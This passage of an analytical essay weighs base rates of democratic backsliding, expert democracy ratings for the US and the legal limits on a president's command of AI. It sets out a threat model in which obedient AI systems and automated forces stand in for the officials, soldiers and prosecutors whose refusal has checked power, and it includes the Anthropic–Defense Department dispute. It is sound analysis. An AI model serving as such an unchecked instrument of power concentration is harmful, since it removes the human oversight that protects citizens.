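Brownlee and Miao found 30 cases of democratic backsliding between 2000 and 2019, counting any drop of at least 0.1 in a democracy's V-Dem electoral score, which runs from 0 to 1. Eight of these (about 27%) ended in breakdown. Of the other 95 democracies, 20 (about 21%) broke down without such a drop beforehand. Brownlee and Miao conclude that backsliding is "a generally nonfatal ailment".

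Yascha Mounk, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, rejects this reading in *The Danger Is Real* (2022), arguing that Brownlee and Miao counted Hungary and the United States as survivors too early. The objection is strongest for Hungary. In Treisman's data, Hungarian democracy had already broken down by 2018 under the V-Dem and Freedom House definitions, which made Hungary the richest country where that had happened. Findings about whether rich democracies survive backsliding therefore depend partly on how researchers classify a few disputed countries. *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022), a sympathetic reply, argues that Brownlee and Miao don't separate backsliding from breakdown sharply enough. Brownlee and Miao answered in *A Quiet Consensus* (2022) that their critics generally agreed with them about how well wealthy democracies endure, and that the objections did not change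 the basic conclusions.

By contrast, Boese and colleagues, whose data start in 1900, had found that more than two-thirds of democracies that began a substantial decline eventually broke down. Their period includes the 1920s and 1930s, when democracies were in much greater danger, so their figure is probably too high for a rich democracy today. Brownlee and Miao's figure is probably too low, because some of the democracies they counted as survivors were still declining when the data ended.

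### Inequality predicts erosion

Wealth and age look much less protective against gradual decline. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2024), political scientists Eli Rau and Susan Stokes studied erosion, in which an elected leader weakens both voters' control over the government and the checks imposed by courts and the legislature. They used V-Dem indicators to identify 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries since 1995, then compared those countries with democracies that had not eroded, using data up to 2020.

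Income inequality was the most reliable predictor of democratic erosion in more than 100 versions of Rau and Stokes's analysis. They measured it by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. The estimated risk of erosion is 4% at Sweden's Gini of 26.4, 8.4% at the American level of 38.4, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. National wealth had a weaker effect that disappeared in some versions. The age of a democracy had no detectable effect, even when they left out the United States.

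The 8.4% is the chance that a country is in an erosion period in a given year, not the chance that one begins. These periods lasted nine years on average. Dividing by that length gives a roughly 1% chance per year that erosion starts in a country as unequal as the United States, and roughly 0.5% in a country with Sweden's level of inequality.

Treisman tested inequality too and found that it did not predict breakdown. Both results can be correct if inequality helps leaders who attack institutions to win power, while other conditions determine whether they manage to end democracy. The yearly risk of breakdown by this route is

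P(breakdown) = P(erosion starts) × P(breakdown | erosion has started).

If erosion has a 1% chance of starting each year, a total annual risk of 1 in 3,000 means that only about one case of erosion in thirty ends in breakdown. That might be true of very rich countries, but there have been too few cases to check. If eight in thirty did, as in Brownlee and Miao's sample of rich and poor countries, the annual risk would be about 1 in 370. Treisman's work is consistent with Rau and Stokes's, but a reader who accepts both has to believe that American institutions are very good at surviving erosion once it has started.

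Rau and Stokes offer a different explanation in AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article for teachers. They argue that wealth and age protected countries against military coups, which used to be the main threat, but protect them less against elected leaders. The evidence on coups supports the first half of this argument. Przeworski and Limongi cite a study by John Londregan and Keith Poole of 121 countries between 1950 and 1982, in which coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the wealthiest. Coups have also become rarer. Treisman, who classified breakdowns partly from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's list of coups, found that coups caused 44% of the breakdowns in the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, but only 23% in the Freedom House data, which begin in 1972. Brownlee and Miao estimate that after 2000 a democracy's yearly chance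 of a coup fell by 0.9 percentage points, while its chance of a takeover by its own leader rose by 0.6.

It is less certain that wealth does little to prevent takeovers by elected leaders. When Treisman separated these takeovers from coups, higher income was associated with a lower risk of both in most of his models. Wealth may therefore do little to stop leaders from weakening democracy but still make it hard for them to end it.

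### Courts and legislatures before and after a decline begins

If rich democracies are good at surviving attacks, their courts and legislatures may be one reason. Rau and Stokes did not test this. They found that "state capacity" made no clear difference to erosion, but they measured it by the quality of the bureaucracy, using a coarse rating that they call imperfect. They could not easily have used courts and legislatures to predict erosion, because they treat a decline in these institutions' independence as one sign of it.

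Studies that examine courts disagree about when they help. In Boese and colleagues' data, courts help both before and during a decline. Kaufman's *Democratic Resilience in the United States* (2025) contrasts this with a finding by Aurel Croissant and Lars Lott that independent courts make backsliding less likely to start but have no effect once it has started. Kaufman also cites Stephan Haggard and Lydia Tiede, who regard courts as a potential check on leaders but find a greater risk of backsliding where legislatures' oversight has weakened.

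The disagreement may arise partly because courts change during a decline. Once a leader has packed the highest court, or the leader's party in the legislature refuses to back the court up, it constrains the leader less than it did when researchers rated it a few years earlier. If so, independent judges matter most before a leader has allies on the bench. Stokes nevertheless sees courts as useful at the later stage in the United States. In an interview, ECPS's *Professor Stokes*, she named courts and civil society as major obstacles to Trump's second administration.

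Institutions have to shape a government's AI before it arrives, so evidence that they prevent democratic declines from starting is more encouraging than evidence that they stop declines later. If Croissant and Lott are right, a country whose democracy ratings have already fallen, as American ratings did in 2025, should expect less help from its courts than their past independence suggests.

Boese and colleagues find that wealth helps democracies mainly before a decline begins. This is almost the reverse of what Brownlee and Miao, and Rau and Stokes, suggest, which is that rich democracies erode but don't collapse. Few rich democracies have declined far enough to settle the question, and those that have may be unusual in other ways.

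### Why the record may not carry over

Researchers know that wealth and democratic survival are correlated, but not why. *Income and Democracy* (2009) warns that some other factor may determine both a country's political regime and its economic growth. Kaufman argues that the relationship may not last, because inequality and weaker social protection have undermined the bargain between capital and labour that supported the rich democracies after 1945. The explanation matters especially for forecasts about AI, because automation would remove some of the possible causes and leave others intact.

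Przeworski's own explanation depends on the army. In his 2004 model, the rich might prefer a friendly dictatorship because it would tax them less. If they try to bring one about, the army supports them with probability q and turns against them otherwise. They make the attempt if

q × U(dictatorship) + (1 − q) × U(failure) > U(democracy),

where U is how much each outcome is worth to them. Wealth protects democracy because failure is more painful for people who have more to lose. Suppose democracy is worth 70 to the rich and dictatorship 90. In a poor country, where failure would leave them with 40, they need a chance of success above 60%. In a rich country, where failure would leave them with 5, they need about 76%. But if a force was certain to obey, q would be 1 and the cost of failure would no longer matter. Przeworski shows that the remaining choice, between democracy and dictatorship,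 does not depend on income at all. In this model a perfectly obedient army would therefore cancel the whole protective effect of wealth.

The source of a country's wealth also seems to matter. Brownlee and Miao find that wealth protects democracy when it comes from production rather than oil, and they exclude oil income from their measure. If AI profits acted like oil revenue, as Forethought suggests they might, they would still appear as ordinary growth in the statistics. An AI boom that doubled American income per head would lower the risk of democratic breakdown in Treisman's model by about a third, even if the government no longer depended on taxing ordinary workers.

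Education may also help explain why rich democracies last. Treisman notes that educated and well-connected citizens can monitor leaders and resist power grabs. Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies with more educated workers lasted longer, but income had a much stronger effect that remained after they controlled for education. If AI did their jobs, citizens would still be educated and could still vote, publish and organise, but they could no longer stop the economy by refusing to work. Automation might also increase inequality. In Rau and Stokes's simplest model, a rise in the American Gini from 38.4 to 45 would raise the risk of being in an erosion period from 8.4% to about 13%.

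The protection a democracy gets from age probably depends on people even more than the protection it gets from wealth, because age protects partly through soldiers' trust in one another's loyalty. This would fit Rau and Stokes's finding that age no longer helps against elected leaders, who can weaken a democracy for years without asking soldiers to do anything. But Treisman's estimates suggest that long experience of democracy may also help against takeovers by leaders, so soldiers' loyalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

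Treisman's work on political norms gives another reason to think armies mattered. Many observers fear that American politicians have become less tolerant of opponents and less restrained. The best evidence he could find that such attitudes destroy democracies came from Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, who rated the main political actors in 20 Latin American countries between 1945 and 2005. Breakdowns were more common where these actors were hostile to democracy. When Treisman repeated the analysis without Argentina and Uruguay, the effect almost vanished. Those two countries had five breakdowns, and before each one the military held radical views and favoured dictatorship. He concludes that declining norms among American politicians are less dangerous as long as generals stay out of politics. An automated force controlled by one politician would remove that reassurance, even if the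 generals still wanted to stay out of politics.

The historical record may still deserve some weight, because wealth remained protective after 2000, when elected leaders replaced military officers as the main threat to democracy. Its effect therefore does not seem to depend on one method of seizing power. But officers and elected leaders both needed people to carry out their orders, so their failures in rich countries can't show whether wealth would protect democracy from a leader who needed far fewer.

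## Expert ratings of democracy in the United States and other AI-leading countries

Expert ratings take into account what a country's government did last year, which Treisman's model leaves out. Every year, people who study a country answer a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive, and a rating organisation combines their answers into a score. One such score is the Liberal Democracy Index from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an international research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg. In 2025 the index fell further in the United States than in any other country.

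### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

At least five experts usually answer each question for each country, working independently. Nord and colleagues report more than 4,200 experts in total, 61% of whom were born or live in the country they mainly rate. Most questions have a few ordered answers. For example, experts choose a number from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 4 (certain or nearly certain) for how likely the legislature is to investigate wrongdoing by the executive.

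Experts apply such scales differently, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model instead of a simple average. The model assumes that expert i gives answer k if

τ(i,k) < z + e(i) ≤ τ(i,k+1),

where z is the true state of the country on this question, e(i) is the expert's error, and the τ values are the points at which that expert switches from one answer to the next. A strict expert has high switching points. Some experts rate several countries, and many also rate short descriptions of imaginary ones, which helps the model to tell a strict expert from a badly governed country. Experts whose answers fit poorly with everyone else's get less weight.

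V-Dem publishes a best estimate of z and a 68% interval, which under the model has a 68% chance of containing the true value. The interval is wider when the experts disagree or when there are few of them.

The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) then combines an electoral score E, which covers elections and the freedoms of expression and association, with a liberal score L, which covers courts, legislative oversight and individual rights:

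LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L.

Because of the last term, honest elections raise the index less in a country where nothing restrains the winner. The United States scored 0.74 for E and 0.75 for L in 2025, which gives an index of about 0.57.

### What fell in the United States

The index had stood at 0.75 a year earlier. The 68% interval for 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62, so even the upper end is far below the 2024 estimate. The drop of 0.18 was the largest one-year fall in the American data, which begin in 1789, and about three times the next-largest fall in any country in 2025. Of the 25,464 country-years that V-Dem has scored, only 36 had a larger drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. This comparison makes the American fall look somewhat more unusual than it was, because many of the scored country-years are for dictatorships whose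 scores were too low to fall by 0.18.

The V-Dem Institute (2026) reports that the United States dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The rank is less reliable than the score because many countries have similar scores. A score of 0.62 would have placed the United States about 42nd, and a score of 0.51 about 62nd. The United States also lost its "liberal democracy" status, but this adds little information. In a commentary printed with the annual report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but call the cut-offs between such categories arbitrary.

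The score for Congress's constraints on the executive fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over 100 years, according to Nord and colleagues. The rating for whether the legislature would investigate the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The rating for oversight by other bodies fell even further, from 3.2 to 1.4, in a period when President Trump dismissed inspectors general at at least 17 agencies. Judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84, although experts saw a substantial decline in the government's compliance with court rulings.

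Between 2023 and 2025, the score for equality before the law and individual liberties also fell, from 0.94 to 0.82, and the score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73. The score for freedom of association fell only from 0.94 to 0.91 in 2025, and the score for suffrage did not change.

Under V-Dem's formula, the published figures imply that the score for checks and rights (L) fell from about 0.89 to 0.75, while the electoral score (E) fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Either fall alone would have lowered the index by 0.09 or 0.10, so the two contributed about equally. The fall in the electoral score came mainly from a decline in freedom of expression.

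The score for the conduct of elections could not have changed in 2025, because experts rate it only in election years. The 2025 score reuses their ratings of the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. If an unfair election in 2026 lowered E by another 0.10 and L stayed the same, the index would fall to about 0.50.

The V-Dem Institute called the 2026 midterms a critical test. Warning signs beforehand included Justice Department lawsuits against 24 states that refused to hand over voter records, and an executive order in which Trump tried to change voting rules, though courts blocked many of its provisions. V-Dem's published ratings end with 2025, so they don't cover the midterms.

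### Smaller declines in other ratings

Other organisations also lowered their ratings of the United States, but by much less. *Democracy Index 2025*, from EIU, the research arm of the Economist Group, gave the country 7.65 out of 10, down 0.2 points, and ranked it 34th of 167 countries. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gave it 81 out of 100, down 3 points and its lowest score since these scores began in 2002. The drop was 18% of the full scale for V-Dem, 3% for Freedom House and 2% for EIU.

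Much of the difference comes from what each organisation counts. Freedom House adds up scores on 25 questions worth up to four points each, many of them about personal freedoms. One is whether elected leaders and legislators determine government policy. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States two points out of four on that question, so even if Congress had no influence, the country could lose only two more points there. The country still gets full marks for the election of its president and Congress and for the opposition's chance of winning power.

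EIU's index includes political participation and political culture, which change little when a president ignores Congress. Its score for the functioning of American government fell from 6.43 to 5.71, the lowest since the index began, but North America's scores for elections and participation have not changed since 2022. V-Dem's index focuses more on the limits that matter in a power grab, which makes it more relevant to forecasters but also more sensitive to mistakes on a few questions.

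Freedom House's method is simpler than V-Dem's. According to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts assess each country, advisers check their conclusions, and the final score is a consensus with Freedom House staff, with no uncertainty interval. The ratings still provide a useful base rate for how often countries lose "free" status. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated free in 2005, 76 stayed free for the next two decades, which implies that about 0.7% lost the status each year. The United States is still some way from losing it, since Lesotho is rated free with 67 points.

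The World Justice Project (2025) rates the rule of law rather than democracy. For its 2025 index, it surveyed more than 215,000 members of the public and 4,100 legal experts, according to The New Times' *Rwanda leads Africa in rule of law, report says*. The United States ranked 27th of 143 countries overall, but 36th for constraints on government powers and 42nd for fundamental rights. Van der Klok, in *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds*, reports that the American score fell and that judicial independence was declining worldwide. The index came out before the end of 2025, so it can't cover the whole year that V-Dem rated.

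EIU credits American courts with limiting the damage in 2025, which fits V-Dem's finding that the courts weakened much less than Congress. Freedom House gives a more mixed account, in which lower courts upheld many challenges to the administration but the Supreme Court often let the disputed measures continue until a final ruling.

The table gives the 2025 scores that Nord and colleagues publish for twelve countries, with standard deviations. The last two columns give the latest ratings from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

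| Country | Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | World rank | Liberal score L (0–1) | Freedom total (0–100) | Political rights (0–40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 9 | 0.94 | 89 | 38 |
| Germany | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 15 | 0.97 | 95 | 40 |
| Netherlands | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 18 | 0.94 | 97 | 39 |
| South Korea | 0.74 ± 0.06 | 22 | 0.91 | 83 | 33 |
| Canada | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 23 | 0.87 | 97 | 39 |
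| Japan | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 24 | 0.90 | 96 | 40 |
| Taiwan | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 29 | 0.89 | 93 | 38 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 30 | 0.90 | 92 | 39 |
| Israel | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 48 | 0.85 | 73 | 34 |
| United States | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 51 | 0.75 | 81 | 32 |
| India | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 105 | 0.58 | 62 | 31 |
| China | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 171 | 0.14 | 9 | −2 |

(China's political rights score is negative because Freedom House can deduct points from governments that deliberately change the ethnic make-up of a territory.)

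The United States scores below every other country in the table except India and China on both political rights and the liberal score, which covers most of the limits on an executive. The democracies that supply the AI industry with chips and equipment all score considerably higher.

The ratings differ for some countries. EIU gives India 6.96 out of 10 and ranks it 47th, while V-Dem ranks it 105th and classifies it as an autocracy. South Korea is barely ahead of the United States in Freedom House's total but far ahead in V-Dem's index. China's V-Dem score is already near the minimum, so it would barely fall if a leader freed himself from the party elite.

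### Could the experts be biased?

All of these ratings depend on judgement, so they could fall because experts have become more pessimistic, even if democracy has not declined. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined facts that need less interpretation, such as how often governing parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. These showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, although indices based on expert opinion were falling. Little and Meng suggested that growing pessimism among experts might explain the difference, but they could not rule out that leaders had turned to subtler ways of weakening democracy that such facts don't reveal.

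Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the counts leave out much of what makes a country democratic. They also argued that V-Dem's records of individual experts' answers gave little support to the idea that experts had grown more pessimistic. Treisman made the narrower complaint that Polity's coders had broken their own rules when they stopped counting the United States as a democracy in 2020.

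Worldwide pessimism can't explain the American fall in 2025. The average Liberal Democracy Index across all countries barely moved, from 0.374 to 0.372, and in 175 of 179 countries the change was not statistically significant. It is possible that the experts on the United States became more pessimistic on their own. Many of them work at universities, which the administration was investigating and whose grants it was freezing, and they follow much the same news. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is always strict, but if all the experts on a country become stricter together, it will record the change as a real decline in democracy. The published uncertainty interval does not include this error. Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, has the same weakness.

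Some evidence suggests that the lower ratings reflect more than a change in the experts' mood. Experts who disliked the president might have lowered every score, but the experts lowered the score for the courts much less than the score for Congress. Freedom House also notes that Trump issued more than 220 executive orders in 2025, more than in his whole first term, while the House of Representatives held only 362 votes, its second-lowest total since 2001. Both numbers fit the experts' view that power moved from Congress to the White House, but neither measures oversight directly, and a quiet legislature may simply agree with the president.

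The direction of the change therefore seems more reliable than its size. If half of the fall were due to mood, the true score would be 0.66, which is still lower than the score of any other democracy in the table except Israel and India.

### What a score can tell an estimator

Brownlee and Miao's data roughly show how much a falling score should change a forecast. The US electoral score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, which just meets their threshold for backsliding. In their data, 8 of the 28 democracies that broke down (29%) had such a drop beforehand, but 22 of the 97 that survived (23%) also had one. Multiplying Treisman's annual risk of 1 in 3,000 by the ratio of these shares, about 1.3, would raise it only to about 1 in 2,400.

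That adjustment is probably too small for a rich democracy, because coups, which can end poorer democracies without any decline beforehand, are rare in rich countries. If every breakdown in a rich democracy came after a visible decline, the ratio would be 4.4 and the annual risk about 1 in 680. Even this higher estimate assumes that leaders still need officials and soldiers as much as they did in the past.

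Scores also go out of date quickly. The American index fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, recovered to 0.79 by 2023 and then dropped to 0.57 by 2025. A prediction for 2025 based on the 2016 score would have been wrong by 0.28, the current gap between Sweden and the United States. Scores can rise quickly too. Mauritius has gained 0.29 since 2023, and South Korea is close to joining V-Dem's list of democratising countries a year after it appeared on the list of declining ones. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of declines in recent decades eventually reversed, although in some cases democracy broke down first. A rating from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the institutions that would face an AI-enabled coup in the 2030s.

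The ratings also don't distinguish checks on power that depend on people's cooperation from those that don't, and a refusal to cooperate can even lower a country's score. EIU marked down the functioning of American government partly because experienced prosecutors resigned rather than pursue cases they considered improper. Their refusal was a check on the president, but EIU counted it as a loss of capable staff. If AI systems replaced the prosecutors and brought any case they were told to, the government would become more effective and its score might recover, even though the president would face one less check on his power.

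Ratings are more useful for judging whether institutions can still influence who controls the government's AI. The American ratings are worrying in this respect because legislative oversight fell furthest. Freedom House reports that the administration withheld money Congress had approved and spent money it had not approved, so Congress might struggle to block an automated force by refusing to fund it. Oversight may recover when the president's opponents control Congress, since they have more reason to investigate him, but the score could fall again just as quickly if they lose their majority at the next election.

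## How far US law limits a president's command of AI

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and it doesn't distinguish between orders to soldiers and orders to machines. The law mostly restrains presidents through the people below them. Officials who commit crimes on a president's orders risk prison, and judges can stop a policy by ordering officials not to carry it out. The Supreme Court has recently freed presidents from much of the criminal law and given them control of agencies that used to be independent. Lower courts are now deciding how far an administration can go in punishing an AI company that limits how the military may use its products.

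### Immunity and pardons

Trump v. United States (2024) arose from Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Delahunty and Yoo note in *The Presidential Immunity Decision* that the indictment mixed official conduct, such as directives to the Justice Department, with phone calls he made as a candidate. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, which include granting pardons and dismissing senior officials. For other official acts they have at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that a prosecution would not intrude on executive branch authority. Private acts have no protection, but courts may not consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. Prosecutors dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election, so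 lower courts never worked out the boundaries of this immunity.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024) objected in her dissent that the Constitution's text contains no such immunity. Delahunty and Yoo also find the majority's reasoning contrary to text and history, though Yoo has long defended broad presidential power. Sotomayor warned that a president would be immune if he ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a rival or organised a military coup to stay in office (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). Chief Justice John Roberts accused the dissenters of fear-mongering with extreme hypotheticals, but he didn't say that prosecutors could bring charges in either case. An order to the armed forces would very probably count as an official act, since the Constitution gives military command to the president, but it is unsettled whether he would have absolute immunity for it.

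The immunity covers only the president. In Sotomayor's example, the SEALs might refuse because they could still go to prison for murder, a threat that would not deter a robot. Prosecutors could charge the engineers who configured the robot or the aides who passed on the order, but there would be fewer of them, and perhaps none if the president could instruct the system directly. The ruling therefore matters more for an automated force than for a human one, because it shields the one person who would still have to act from most of the threat of prosecution.

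A president can protect the remaining humans by pardoning them for any federal crime they have already committed, even before anyone brings charges. Pardons don't cover state crimes, civil damages or impeachment, but they do cover crimes under the local laws of Washington, D.C., which belongs to no state. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump granted clemency to more than 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, so future accomplices have some reason to hope for the same.

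Pardons weaken the deterrent in Dragu and Polborn's model, in which officials who carry out illegal policies risk punishment by a later government. If the ruler pardons accomplices with probability p before falling, their expected cost drops from t × s × K to

t × s × K × (1 − p).

An official who thinks a pardon is 90% likely faces only a tenth of the deterrent that federal law would otherwise provide. But a president has no legal duty to keep a promise of a pardon and might lose office before signing it, so a cautious official might consider a pardon much less likely.

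### Removal power and the agencies that might oversee AI

According to the unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives the president full control of everyone who exercises executive power. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Supreme Court allowed an exception by letting Congress protect the commissioners of some agencies from dismissal without good cause. The Court ended that exception on 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter.

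Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC Act allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*). Trump gave none of these reasons, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The Court sided with him 6–3, holding that Congress can't give this kind of job protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power (Sidley, *The End of the Independent Agency*). Members of at least eight agencies had sued over their own dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

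Roberts left room for some exceptions, giving the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as examples of offices that don't necessarily have executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The same day, the Court ruled narrowly for a Federal Reserve official because the administration had not let her argue her case when Trump fired her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). In a dissent that ABA Journal quotes, Justice Clarence Thomas complained that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

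Justice Elena Kagan had defended independent agencies in September 2025, when the Court allowed Trump to keep Slaughter out of office during the lawsuit. In a dissent that Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, she wrote that siding with Trump meant "overriding rather than accepting Congress's judgment about agency design", according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*. In her view, the agency's design was for Congress to decide, and Congress had done so in a law that the Court upheld in 1935.

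Defenders of the ruling reply that voters can't hold commissioners to account. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts's reasoning that officials answer to the people only if they answer to the president, whom the people elect. Lucas and O’Neil (2026), in *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, add his historical argument that the Constitutional Convention chose a single president even though some delegates wanted an executive council, fearing that a single executive would be "the foetus of monarchy". Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the power belongs to any president, so Trump's opponents will have it when they win.

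This argument is a serious one when applied to AI. If a board of experts controlled the government's AI and the AI did harm, voters could not remove those responsible, and the board would itself be a small group with great power. The argument works for ordinary policy, where voters can judge the results and choose someone else. It works less well for a second-term president, whom the Constitution bars from running again, and elections offer no protection against a president who uses the government's AI to avoid losing them.

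An AI regulator that licensed models or punished companies would exercise executive power, so after Slaughter the president could dismiss its heads at will. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Such an agency could probably inspect the government's AI and publish its findings, much as the Government Accountability Office audits spending for Congress, but it couldn't order anyone to switch a system off. Automating an agency's work would make the removal power more valuable to a president. A new agency head today inherits thousands of career staff who may delay orders or object to them. If AI systems did the staff's work, a president could change the whole agency's behaviour overnight by replacing its head.

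### Limits that remain

During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Courts still follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress:

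- **Congress has authorised the act.** The president's power is at its greatest. An example would be buying military drones with money that Congress approved for them.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends on circumstances. Much government use of AI probably belongs here, because Congress has legislated so little about it.
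- **Congress has forbidden the act.** The president's power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Paying for a robot force after Congress refused the money would fall here, and so would using troops at home in ways that the Posse Comitatus Act forbids and the Insurrection Act doesn't permit.

Truman gave the mills back the same day. The government had left the steel companies' own managers in charge, so if he had kept the mills, those managers and hundreds of thousands of workers would have had to decide whether to keep running them for him. A president who seized an automated data centre would need far fewer people to keep it running.

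The other legal limits also depend on someone to enforce them.

| Limit | Who must act for it to bind | If AI does the government's work |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Prosecutors whom the president doesn't control | Deters only the people who command or configure the AI |
| Injunctions (court orders to do or stop something) | A judge, and officials who obey | Weaker if no official stands between the president and the system |
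| Appropriations | Congress, and officials who won't spend without its approval | Still block new purchases, but equipment already bought keeps working |
| Impeachment | A majority of the House, two-thirds of the Senate, and forces that accept the new president | The votes count as before, but the AI must stop obeying the old president |
| State governments | Governors, state prosecutors and police | Prosecution still works against people; withholding state staff matters less |
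| Congressional investigations | Committees, and witnesses who talk | Fewer witnesses, though computer logs could replace some of them |

Injunctions are especially vulnerable to automation. The Supreme Court has long been reluctant to let judges give orders to the president personally, so judges usually direct injunctions at cabinet secretaries and other subordinates. If an AI system took its instructions straight from the president, a judge might have no subordinate to name. In addition, the marshals who enforce court orders belong to the Justice Department, and a president can pardon criminal contempt of court.

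Congress's control of spending is a stronger limit. The Constitution forbids spending without Congress's approval, and it bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. A president would therefore need Congress's help repeatedly while building an automated force. But refusing money would be more effective before the force existed than after, because unpaid soldiers eventually leave, while robots need only power and spare parts.

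Impeachment has never removed a president. The House has impeached presidents four times, and the Senate acquitted each time. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump, ten short of the number required. The threat of removal may still influence a president whose own party is turning against him.

The Supreme Court ruled in Printz v. United States (1997) that the federal government can't make state officers carry out a federal programme. States can therefore obstruct a president by refusing to help, because federal agencies have too few people to do the work themselves. Cheap AI labour could end that shortage. State criminal law would be a more durable limit, since no president can pardon state crimes. Its main weakness is that federal officers can claim immunity for acts that federal law authorised.

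### Legal powers over AI companies

Presidents can't yet build advanced AI without private companies, so a company's refusal to cooperate might also limit their command of it. But the law gives presidents several ways to pressure a company.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to fill defence orders ahead of others. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but Trump revoked that order in 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its AI without limits on use. According to Lawfare, the administration then apparently dropped the idea, so no court has decided whether the Act allows such a demand.

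A president needs no special powers to set terms for AI companies through procurement. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The department's own lawyers, who work for the president, make the initial judgement about what is lawful, and on many uses of AI there is little law for them to apply. A company that signs gives up its right to object to those uses.

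By declaring a national emergency, a president gains more than a hundred powers under federal law. One of the older ones lets a president who proclaims a threat of war take over or close facilities for wire communication, and it is unclear whether that would include data centres. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that, so ending one may take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

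Export controls let the Commerce Department decide which technologies companies may supply abroad, and Congress has exempted these decisions from much of the usual court review. American controls on AI have mostly concerned chips, but the directive of 12 June 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's models showed that the government can also restrict a single company's software. Leading AI companies sell worldwide, so even one that refused all government contracts could lose foreign sales under such controls.

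All of these powers have legitimate uses, and a government that couldn't control exports or buy what its army needed would be weak. Companies also bargain knowing that the same administration can use any of these powers.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these terms and couldn't see how the department used Claude. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept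 "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from government work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

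Officials obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, acting on a social media post. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission also stopped using it, although Congress had designed both to be independent and the Slaughter ruling was still months away. Their compliance is weak evidence of how soldiers would respond to an order to fire on a crowd, because dropping a software supplier is a far smaller matter. But it suggests that job protection for agency heads had already become a limited check on the president.

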